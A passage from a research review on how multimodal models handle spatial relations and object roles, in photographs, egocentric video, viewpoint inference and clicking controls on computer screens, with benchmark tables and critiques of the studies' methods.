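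They tested ten multimodal models on drawings of coloured shapes and on the What'sUp photographs. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered both "Is X to the left or right of Y?" and the question with the names swapped correctly. From the accuracy and the pair score, it is possible to work out how often a model got exactly one question right, usually because it gave the same relation both times. These are the results for What'sUp:

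| Model | Scene given as | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | Photograph | 94.3% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| | Text | 85.2% | 6.3% | 8.5% |
| | Text, language model alone | 81.8% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Photograph | 89.2% | 10.3% | 0.5% |
| | Text | 63.6% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| | Text, language model alone | 31.0% | 66.5% | 2.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | Photograph | 72.9% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
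| | Text | 65.8% | 32.3% | 1.8% |
| | Text, language model alone | 46.5% | 52.1% | 1.4% |

Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B failed on more than a third of the pairs. The language model it was built from failed on more than two thirds, so multimodal training seems to have helped with written scenes as well. On the coloured shapes, however, the language model alone did slightly better. The most extreme cases were the Vicuna language models inside four of the LLaVA models. On the shapes, they nearly always answered "left" or "above", which gave them 50 percent accuracy but no correct pairs.

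The written scenes show that language models can mishandle relations even when they don't have to interpret an image. Role binding may not be the only cause, because a model answering from text must first work out where each object is, and it can fail at that too. When the researchers swapped the objects' positions instead of their names, Qwen3-VL-8B got 62.0 percent of the written pairs right, almost the same as its 63.6 percent for swapped names. All ten models also did better with photographs than with text, so their error rate on text doesn't indicate how many of their errors on photographs come from language.

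### Separating location from role

Song and colleagues then looked inside three of the models: LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. Their patching experiment with swapped positions, described earlier, traced location information from the visual tokens to the words naming the objects and on to the final token. When they swapped the names instead, copying the visual tokens couldn't change the answer, because the image comes before the question and its tokens are therefore identical in both runs. Copying the vectors of the two object names in the middle layers, or that of the final token in late layers, restored the original answer.

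The words naming each object therefore carry both its location and its role. The researchers altered these separately. They first swapped the location information carried by the two objects' words in the question, using vectors that correspond to the spatial IDs described earlier, and left the roles and the image unchanged. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 75.0 percent of cases for LLaVA, 93.8 percent for InternVL and 87.5 percent for Pixtral. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

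For the roles, they compared the vector $h$ of the same object's name when it was the target and when it was the reference object, and averaged the difference over many objects:

$$d = \text{average of }(h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{reference}})$$

A target usually comes first in a sentence, so $d$ might have captured only word order. To prevent this, the researchers also used questions that name the reference object first, such as "Relative to the laptop, is the mug on the left or right?" The difference pointed in much the same direction for different objects. When the researchers subtracted $d$ from the target's name and added it to the reference object's name, the models favoured the correct answer less than they did after random changes.

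They could also strengthen the roles by doing the opposite:

$$h'_{\text{target}} = h_{\text{target}} + \alpha d \qquad\qquad h'_{\text{reference}} = h_{\text{reference}} - \alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. They chose it, along with the layer, using drawings of shapes and then applied the same settings to half of the What'sUp photographs. The table gives the share of name-swapped pairs that each model got right, before and after:

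| Model | Photograph | Text | Text, language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70.6% → 73.9% | 52.2% → 54.9% | 38.6% → 43.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 96.1% → 96.6% | 78.7% → 80.9% | 46.9% → 50.3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 69.1% → 72.3% | 57.8% → 65.7% | 50.0% → 58.8% |

The consistent gains are good evidence that weak role signals cause some errors, but the gains are small for photographs. Pixtral still failed on more than a quarter of the photograph pairs, so either most of its errors have another cause or this method corrects the roles only partly. The method also only works if the word that names the target is identified in advance. That is easy with a fixed question template, but with a free-form request, identifying the target is the problem the model was supposed to solve.

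The patching results are also limited because Song and colleagues used only pairs that the models had answered correctly. The traced path shows how the models reach a right answer, but it doesn't show where a particular error arose.

### Both halves right, the combination wrong

Abtahi and Maksud measured the two halves of the problem separately. Their 192 generated images each show one person in red and one in blue, with one doing something to the other, such as pushing or feeding. A model answers three kinds of question:

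- Who is performing the action in the image?
- Who is performing it according to a sentence, with no image?
- Does the sentence correctly describe who is performing it in the image?

The sentences are in six languages, and half of the sentences name the person acted on first, as in "Blue is pushed by red". The roles of actor and person acted on differ from those of target and reference object, but the task is similar because only grammar shows who does what.

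Qwen3-VL-8B is the clearest case of a model that has two pieces of information but fails to combine them. It identified the person acting in 99.0 percent of the images. It also correctly read every Japanese sentence that named this person first and every Turkish sentence that named the other person first. A simple program comparing those two answers would have been right about 99 percent of the time. When the model had to make the comparison itself, it was right for only 63.3 percent of the Japanese sentences and 65.1 percent of the Turkish ones, where guessing would score 50 percent.

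Some of the gap may come from a bias toward answering yes. LLaVA-OneVision-7B accepted nearly every sentence, which by itself produces a score near 50 percent. Abtahi and Maksud report such cases separately. Other low scores reflect misreading of the sentence. MiniCPM-V-4.5 scored 6.8 percent on German sentences that named the person acted on before the person acting. A score so far below chance suggests that the model consistently took whoever was named first to be the one acting. It also had trouble with these sentences when there was no image.

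Telling the models to identify each person's role before answering didn't reliably help and often made their answers worse. But the prompt still limited the reply to a single letter, so the models couldn't write down the two roles and compare them.

Using a larger model seems to remove most of the difficulty, at least for two people in a clear image. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90 percent in every language when the person acted on came first.

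### The right box with the wrong role

Everyday video is harder. *EgoSPARK* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from cameras worn by people doing manual tasks. Models had to answer questions about cause and effect, such as what would have happened if a tortilla had not been unfolded. They also had to draw boxes around the hands and objects involved and label each as a hand, a tool or the thing acted on. When a knife cuts a tortilla, for example, the knife is the tool and the tortilla is the thing acted on.

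The researchers looked at the tools and acted-on objects that a system had boxed correctly, with an IoU of at least 0.3, and counted how many had the wrong role:

| System | Wrong role, among correctly boxed objects | Share of all hands and objects boxed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SPARK-G (9B), trained for this task | 8.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.4% | 19.7% |
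| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.5% | 12.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 37.3% | 10.7% |

A test that scored only the boxes would not catch any of these errors. But missed objects were a much bigger problem than wrong roles. Even GPT-6.1 Sol left more than two thirds of the hands and objects unboxed (last column), partly because it first had to find the right moment in the video.

Kim and colleagues tested whether two models could identify objects' roles without having to locate the objects first, by giving them the correct moments and boxes. Qwen3.6-27B labelled 83.5 percent of the tools and acted-on objects correctly, and GLM-4.6V-Flash 72.2 percent. In almost every error, the model swapped the two roles, most often by calling an acted-on object a tool. Labelling every object "acted on" would have scored 86 percent, because such objects outnumber tools by about six to one. When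 both roles count equally, however, both models scored higher than this rule, with 86.2 percent for Qwen and 74.5 percent for GLM, compared with 50 percent for the rule.

The roles are fairly clear to people. When two annotators boxed the same hand or object in the same event, they gave it the same role 97.2 percent of the time.

This is only indirect evidence about phrases like "the mug left of the laptop". In these videos, a model has to judge from the action which object is the tool, while in a referring expression the grammar specifies the roles. In both cases, an accurate box doesn't guarantee that the model knows the object's role.

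### A viewpoint inferred, stated or shown

Sometimes the wording also has to supply the viewpoint. If a person remembers seeing a book to the left of the bed while changing the bulb in a floor lamp, then "left" means left as seen from the lamp. Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Contextual Observer Grounding*, tested whether models can work this out in 47 simulated houses. There were 813 descriptions, each in three versions:

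- **Inferred:** the sentence mentions only the activity, such as replacing the bulb, and the model receives up to 30 pictures of the house.
- **Stated:** the sentence also names the floor lamp, and the pictures are the same.
- **Shown:** the model receives one picture taken from the speaker's position, and the sentence says only that the book was to the left of the bed.

In the first two versions, the model chose the most suitable picture and marked a point in it. The book was usually absent from the pictures, so the model had to mark where it would have been. The score is the distance between the marked point and the true one, measured so that the full width or height of the picture counts as 1. Lower is better:

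| Model | Inferred | Stated | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.232 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 0.294 | 0.282 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.372 | 0.369 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.489 | 0.487 | 0.434 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.488 |

Naming the lamp as the speaker's position reduced the error by 0.012 at most, while showing the view from there helped nearly every model and cut GPT-5.4's error by about 40 percent. Inferring the speaker's position was therefore a small part of the difficulty. Models given that position still had to infer what the room looked like from it.

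However, showing the view also makes the task easier for reasons unrelated to viewpoint. The model no longer has to search 30 pictures for the right one. The researchers also pointed the camera at the reference object, so the correct point probably tends to lie near the middle of the picture, where a vague guess gives a smaller error. If the correct points were spread evenly over a picture, always marking the centre would give an average error of about 0.38, which is close to what several models achieved in the first two versions.

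Some of the measured error comes from the output format. The pictures were 512 pixels wide, and the prompt asked for pixel positions, but Qwen3-VL-32B often answered on its usual scale of 0 to 1,000. In the inferred version, 21.0 percent of its answers had a horizontal position outside the picture. Other answers on that scale can fall inside the picture but in the wrong place. For example, 500 is the middle of the scale but lies near the right edge of the picture, which alone adds an error of almost 0.5. This confusion of scales may explain why the 32B model did worse than the 8B model in all three versions. Gemini Robotics-ER made similar errors. Gemma 4 had a different problem. It gave a usable answer to only about 40 percent of the descriptions in the first two versions, and the average error leaves out the rest.

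In a small test with pictures of two real houses, people judged whether each marked point was right, so the results did not depend on the distance measure. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 29 percent of the descriptions when it had to infer the viewpoint, 21 percent when the sentence stated it and 41 percent when the picture showed it. With 34 descriptions per version, the drop from 29 to 21 percent amounts to three answers. The test supports the view that stating the viewpoint helps little, but it is too small to measure the effect.

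Shirasaka and colleagues also tried to help Qwen3-VL-8B by marking positions in the pictures. Marking only the speaker's position increased the model's error in the inferred version from 0.372 to 0.398, while marking the reference object as well reduced it to 0.342. Written steps worked better. The most detailed prompt had the model define the viewing direction, locate the reference object, list nearby objects and only then place the target, which cut the error to 0.294. However, the model failed to give a usable answer 15 percent of the time with this prompt, so the true gain is smaller if those were the harder cases.

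### Finding the reference object first

Developers can also train a model to follow such steps. *CoT Referring* (Dong, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "the boy playing with a dog near the car". To identify the right boy, a model should find the car, then the dog near it, and then the boy playing with that dog. The method trains a model to write its answer in this order, with a box for each object. The target always comes last, so the order shows which object is meant and which ones only help to locate it.

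They made the training examples from the RefCOCO sets in four steps:

1. One language model listed the objects in each description, worked out how many links separated each from the target, and rewrote the description to start with the most distant one.
2. A second language model checked that no object was missing and that the order was right.
3. A multimodal model drew a box around each object.
4. GPT-4o checked every box, and the target's box also had to overlap the known answer with an IoU above 0.7.

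About 20,000 of 31,000 examples remained, at a total cost of roughly $47. In training, an error on the target counted more than an error on any one reference object. For a description with three reference objects, the target's box had a weight of four and each reference object's box had a weight of one.

To find out which part of the method mattered, Dong and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested the model on RefCOCOg. The score is the overlap between predicted and true masks divided by their union, both totalled over all images:

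| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Target only | 70.0% |
| Adding boxes for the reference objects | 71.2% |
| Writing the reference objects first | 73.8% |
| Giving the target more weight | 75.9% |
| Adding points inside the box to guide the mask | 77.2% |

Changing the order added 2.6 points, more than twice as much as the extra boxes did. This supports the idea that a model does better when it identifies the reference object before choosing the target. The last step improves the outline and has little to do with relations.

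When the researchers skipped both sets of checks on the examples, the score fell from 75.9 to 69.1 percent, slightly below that of the model trained on targets alone. Wrong boxes for reference objects can evidently cancel the whole benefit of including those objects in training.

Dong and colleagues also collected 3,700 descriptions with long chains of objects. Writing the reference objects first raised the average IoU of the model's masks on these descriptions from 59.8 to 62.6 percent. The gain shrank from 3.9 points for the shortest chains in this set to 2.6 points for the longest, whereas it should have been largest for the longest chains if the right order were the main thing missing. For boxes, the finished model scored 67.3 percent, barely ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 67.0 percent, although Qwen had no training in this method. All these scores are lowered both by choosing the wrong object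 and by outlining the right one poorly, so they don't show how often the method corrected the choice of object.

A weakness of the method is that an early mistake affects every later step. In some of the failures that Dong and colleagues show, the model marked an object that resembled the reference object and then missed the target. For example, if a desk holds a silver laptop and a grey one, and the request is for "the mug left of the silver laptop", a model that picks the grey laptop may then choose the mug beside it, and every later step will look correct. If a model picks the right laptop 80 percent of the time, and then the right mug 95 percent of the time, it gets both right in only 76 percent of cases. It may also pick the wrong laptop and still find the right mug by luck, when the same mug is to the left of both laptops. Dong and colleagues don't report how common these failures are.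 When the reference object has look-alikes, the model has to distinguish it from them first, which is the same problem models already have with the target.

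## Finding controls on a computer screen

A sign-up page might show five identical white boxes, each with a small label above it. Because the boxes look the same, an agent told to "click the box below Email" has to find the "Email" label, work out which box is directly below it, and click that box rather than the label. Other screens have icons a few pixels wide, or a table with a "Delete" button in every row. To click "the Delete button beside report.pdf", an agent has to make out fine detail and choose, from several similar buttons, the one next to that file name.

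Screens are easier to search than photographs in some ways. The layout is flat, it is usually clear whose left the user means, and most controls have text that a model can read.

A wrong click can do more harm than a wrong box on a photograph. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to review an invoice. Clicking the empty background may have no effect, but clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details" could start a payment. Other wrong buttons could delete a file or send confidential information to the wrong person, and a correct click afterwards may not undo the damage. The usual score, point-in-box accuracy, counts all these errors equally.

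### Current scores on ScreenSpot-Pro

*ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, tests models on professional software, where high-resolution displays and complex layouts make the targets smaller. The test has 1,581 items covering 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026).

The best scores are now high. Part of the table comes from *MHVF* (2026), which collects results from other papers, and *BiGrounder* (2026), which presents a training method.

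| System | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | *GroundAnything* |
| GPT-5.5, with crops that narrow in stages | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, with zooming | 80.1% | *MHVF* |
| GroundAnything | 76.0% | *GroundAnything* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with ConClick training and a second look | 72.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2% | *BiGrounder* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

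An agent usually needs many clicks to finish a task. If each click independently succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, a series of ten would all succeed only 49 percent of the time. Real agents should do better, because most everyday clicks are easier than the ones in this test and an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *BiGrounder* lists Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before any extra training, at 64.5 percent, while *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) lists the same model at 31.7 percent. Differences in the prompt, image size or coordinate format could explain this 32.8-point gap, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

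Icons are much harder for models to find than text. In *AutoGUIWorld*, the model found 41.2 percent of text targets and 16.2 percent of icons before training on simulated computer tasks, and 72.0 and 32.9 percent afterward. The gap grew from 25.0 to 39.1 percentage points.

High scores on ScreenSpot-Pro also don't carry over fully to other software. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) presents a method that has a model examine parts of the screen more closely before it clicks. The method was 75.9 percent accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro but only 44.7 percent accurate on UI-Vision, a collection of desktop screenshots in which about a third of the instructions are spatial.

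### Seven relations in GUI-Primitives

When a click misses in ScreenSpot-Pro, the score doesn't show which skill failed. Jahin and Parvez designed GUI-Primitives to find out. Its 994 items form 497 pairs. The two items in a pair share a screenshot, a reference control and two candidate controls, but the relation and the target change. In 253 pairs, the instructions also differ in other wording, such as the verb.

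Each of the seven relations has 142 items. Of these items, 290 use real screenshots from UI-Vision. The other 704, including all the containment and occlusion items, use simpler screens that the researchers generated.

The researchers tested 19 models, running the commercial ones in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 31.3 percent correct overall and 32.4 percent on 185 items that people had checked. GPT-5 followed with 26.5 percent overall, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, scored 22.0 percent. Llama-3.2-11B scored 1.2 percent, partly because it answered with the top left corner of the screen on nearly half of the items.

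To see where the clicks went, Jahin and Parvez pooled the results of all 19 models:

| Relation | On the target | On the other candidate | On neither | Right choice, when on a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List order (first, second) | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Vertical (above, below) | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
| Horizontal (left, right) | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Nearness (nearest, farthest) | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
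| Occlusion (visible, partly hidden) | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Alignment (same row, same column) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Containment (inside, outside) | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |

The remaining answers contained no usable coordinates. Only about 3 percent of all wrong answers landed on the other candidate, and nearly all the rest missed both candidates.

When a click landed on a candidate, it was the right one 82 to 90 percent of the time for direction, nearness and list order. A model that ignored the relation would be right about 50 percent of the time, so this is good evidence that models respond to these words. But for horizontal relations, only 16 percent of clicks landed on a candidate, and those items were probably easier than the rest.

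For containment and occlusion, the models chose the right candidate only slightly more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. This doesn't prove that they can't understand these relations. The containment figure is based on 157 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 63 percent, and the 142 containment items use only four reference controls. The alignment figure is also unreliable, since it falls from 72.8 to 52.9 percent when clicks near a candidate are also counted.

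People chose the correct control 96.9 percent of the time, but their task was easier because they picked between two boxes, while the models could click anywhere on the screen. A closer comparison counts only the clicks that landed on one of the two candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 clicked on a candidate in 62 of the 185 checked items and chose the right one in 60 of those 62, or 96.8 percent. This comparison favors the model, though, because it leaves out the 123 items on which the model hit neither candidate.

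GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests and would probably do much better. Among ten of the models, those that scored higher on GUI-Primitives also tended to score higher on ScreenSpot-Pro (rank correlation 0.74). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.98.

### Marking the two candidates

If models mostly fail to locate the candidates, showing them where the candidates are should help. Jahin and Parvez tested this with mark prompting. They numbered only the two candidates and varied the order of the numbers.

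| Model | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B, trained on screens | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

The first three models gained 35 to 57 points. Claude Opus 4.7 gained only 9, which could be chance.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because a random choice between two marks is right half the time. OS-Atlas did no better than guessing, and Qwen2.5-VL did only slightly better. Their scores rose mainly because the marks ruled out the rest of the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than guessing, although in the test without marks it almost always chose correctly when its answer was one of the two candidates. It may have had trouble with the marks or the answer format.

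GPT-5's results are the best evidence that finding the candidates was the obstacle. It clicked on a candidate in 57 of the 185 checked items without marks, and chose the right one in about 160 with marks. Even if those 160 included all 57, it must have chosen correctly on about 80 percent of the items where it had missed both candidates without marks.

Marks can also reduce accuracy. With marks, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on list order fell from 81 to 49 percent, about the level of guessing. Two Qwen models on InstanceBench did worse at naming a numbered box than at drawing their own.

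The researchers could mark the right two controls only because they already knew the answer. In practice, another program would have to detect and number every control on the screen, perhaps dozens of them. The agent couldn't choose a control the program had missed.

Two other methods don't need the candidates, but neither clearly helped Qwen2.5-VL. A prompt that named the relation and asked for step-by-step reasoning added 0.5 points, and altering the model's internal values added 1.5. The model could identify the relation correctly in its written reasoning and still click in the wrong place.

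### The same control, named or described

Unlike GUI-Primitives, *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models find the same targets by name and by relation, using 390 steps from saved web pages. Each target has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The relational instruction uses the nearest other control as the reference object.

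The researchers also changed the appearance of each page in three ways:

- They shrank the whole page to 70 percent, as a browser's zoom setting would.
- They changed the styling and shuffled the order of the buttons.
- They reduced the size of the text but kept the layout.

They tested three models with 7 billion parameters. UI-TARS-1.5 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with extensive further training on screens, and GTA1 is a version of UI-TARS-1.5 trained with rewards for correct clicks. These are the averages of results with and without written reasoning:

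| Model | Direct | Relational | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

The models could usually find a control when given its name, but replacing the name with a relation lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points. The screenshots and targets were the same, so neither small targets nor lost detail can explain most of this drop.

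Some of the drop may come from ambiguous instructions. Several buttons can be above "Email", and the instruction doesn't specify the nearest one. Wang and colleagues checked the items by hand and rejected unclear instructions, but without a human score it is hard to tell how much ambiguity remained.

Some failures are specific to screens. When asked to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the label instead of the box below it. Another model, asked to find the link to the left of "Side effects", correctly named it as "Interactions" but then clicked a link on the right.

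Changes in appearance affected accuracy much less. Zooming out lowered it by 3 to 8 points. New styling and smaller text changed it by less than 3 points in either direction, and only one of those 24 comparisons was statistically significant.

However, average accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change. New styling changed whether the click was correct in 14.9 percent of cases, almost as often as zooming out did (15.5 percent). With new styling, 378 answers became wrong and 320 became right, so the changes nearly cancelled out. With zooming out, 485 became wrong and only 241 became right.

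Wang and colleagues think the models do worse after zooming because they have memorised where controls usually appear. A simpler possible explanation is that a control at 70 percent zoom is harder to see and hit because it covers only about half its former area. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

More training on screens didn't reliably improve relational accuracy. UI-TARS-1.5 was better than the original Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but 10 points worse on relational ones. GTA1's much higher score suggests that rewarding correct clicks may help, although GTA1 was also trained on different data. When Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5 a little further on altered pages or ordinary screenshots, its average accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

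Written reasoning reduced UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 to 49 points, but it lowered GTA1's accuracy in every condition.

The two tests also give conflicting results on direction. In GUI-Primitives, when models reached a candidate, they were right 97 percent of the time for "left of" and 72 percent for "right of". In GUI-Perturbed, models did better on "right" than on "left" or "above". It is therefore doubtful that models have a general preference for one side of the screen.

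### Wrong controls and missed clicks

Jahin and Parvez conclude that most failures on GUI-Primitives come from failing to locate the candidates rather than from misunderstanding the relation. The pattern seems different for photographs. In more than half of the relational failures on InstanceBench, the model clearly selected another object of the same kind.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two tests classify errors. GUI-Primitives considers only the correct control and one wrong control. If these are the first and second boxes on the sign-up page, a click on the fourth counts as a miss of both. InstanceBench would count the same click as a switch to a similar object.

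Zhang and colleagues looked at what wrong clicks hit. They collected 161,640 predictions from ten models on five sets of screenshots, including ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, and used a detector to outline every control. Depending on the set, on average 74 to 88 percent of wrong clicks landed on another control, compared with about 23 to 39 percent for random clicks. The detector makes mistakes, but two people checked 100 clicks that the software had classed as hitting something other than the target and agreed with it on 92.

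On both screens and photographs, most wrong answers land on another object, so the two are more alike than the first comparison suggests. But on a crowded toolbar, a click that narrowly misses its target can hit the next icon. Wrong clicks were always denser near the target than elsewhere, which suggests that poor aim causes some of them. Most wrong clicks on controls landed farther away, outside a rectangle three times the target's width and height. For an icon 20 pixels wide, though, that rectangle extends only 20 pixels beyond each side, so some of these clicks may also be near misses.

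Other wrong clicks on GUI-Primitives landed on or near the reference control. In 28 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21 percent of GPT-5's, the click was within one diagonal of the reference control's box. Some of these clicks could be near misses of a target next to the reference control, but the pattern also fits models confusing the target with the reference object, as seen in photographs.

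In about a quarter of the pairs that these two models failed, they clicked in nearly the same place for both instructions, so the relation had little effect on the answer. The 90 percent success rate among clicks that reached a candidate therefore doesn't represent performance on the whole test. GUI-Perturbed's large drop for relational instructions supports the same conclusion.

Training against specific wrong controls can help. Zhang and colleagues collected 4,292 examples in which two models had clicked the same wrong control. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give the target region a higher score than the wrong one, using the loss

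$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m + S_{\text{wrong}} - S_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

Here $S$ measures the attention that a region receives, and $m$ is a margin of 0.3. The loss shrinks as $S$ for the target rises relative to $S$ for the wrong control. A second loss compares the target with several other high-scoring regions at once.

This training raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.7 to 66.0 percent. About two thirds of the improvement came from fewer clicks on the background and fewer unusable answers, which together fell from 11.5 to 3.7 percent of all answers. Clicks on wrong controls fell only from 33.8 to 30.3 percent. Training on the same number of ordinary examples also raised accuracy, to 59.9 percent. The untrained model used a different prompt and coordinate scale, which may account for part of its lower score.

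### Size, resolution and the number of controls

Target size clearly matters, but GUI-Primitives can't isolate its effect because most of the small targets are in real screenshots, which are also more crowded than the generated screens. Models hit 9.2 percent of the largest quarter of targets and 2.2 percent of the smallest quarter. The median target covers 0.05 percent of the image in real screenshots, compared with 1.3 percent on the generated screens. About 2 percent of all clicks on real screenshots hit the target, compared with about 11 percent of clicks by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

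Jahin and Parvez also used a looser measure, which accepts any click within two target diagonals of the target's centre. On generated screens, models scored 62 to 76 percent by this measure, and the researchers conclude that most errors there were slight imprecision. But the accepted circle is very large. For a target of width $w$ and height $h$, its area is

$$\pi\left(2\sqrt{w^2+h^2}\right)^2 \ge 8\pi\,wh \approx 25\,wh$$

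For the median generated target, this is about a third of the screen. Even Llama, which hit only 1.7 percent of these targets, scored 62 percent on the looser measure. The looser measure is therefore poor evidence that the models had found the right control.

Shrinking the images probably makes the task harder. The researchers reduced screenshots to at most 1,500 pixels on the longer side before sending them to the commercial models. On a widescreen image of that size, the median real target would be about 25 pixels square, slightly smaller than the area covered by one of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens. They didn't compare these results with results on full-size images.

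Heavy blurring lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 22.0 to 16.7 percent, compared with 6.5 percent for a blank screen, so much of what the model got right depended on the general layout. But most of its successes were on large generated controls, so we can't infer much from this about tiny icons.

Accuracy gains from closer views are stronger evidence that lost detail matters in professional software. The method from *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on icons from 14.1 to 40.6 percent in computer-aided design programs and from 35.8 to 67.9 percent in office programs. Zhang and colleagues had their trained model compare its first click with clicks from three enlarged crops, which raised its overall accuracy from 66.0 to 72.4 percent. As with photographs, cropping also removes competing objects, so sharper detail may not explain the whole gain.

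The effect of the number of controls is harder to test, because none of these experiments added controls while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that particular look-alike controls contribute more to errors than the total number of controls. In 55 to 79 percent of cases where at least two of the ten models were wrong, two or more clicked the same wrong control. Errors caused by crowding alone should be spread across more controls.

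### Masks, clicks and list positions

The form of the answer could also explain part of the difference between screens and photographs. The main models on InstanceBench draw masks, and a mask that covers only part of an object can still show which object the model chose. A click just outside a button doesn't show which button the model chose.

*Seg2Click* (2026) tests whether masks help on screens by training models to mark the area where a click would work. A version built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 47.0 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points more than GUI-Actor, an earlier method with the same base model. But GUI-Actor doesn't write coordinates either, so the gain doesn't show whether masks work better than written coordinates. The largest version, built on Qwen3.5-9B, scored 55.2 percent, below the 65.2 percent that *BiGrounder* lists for Qwen3.5-9B without this training. The setups differ,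 but there is no clear sign that masks solve the problem.

List order was the easiest relation on GUI-Primitives, but ranks were among the hardest descriptions on InstanceBench, partly because the two tests use different ranks. On GUI-Primitives, a model has to find the first or second item, while Li and colleagues excluded "first" and "last" from the ordinal descriptions in InstanceBench and required at least three candidates. They classed "first" as an extremal description, and models were much more accurate on those than on ordinal ones in photographs too. The high scores on screens therefore don't show that a model could find the seventh item in a menu.
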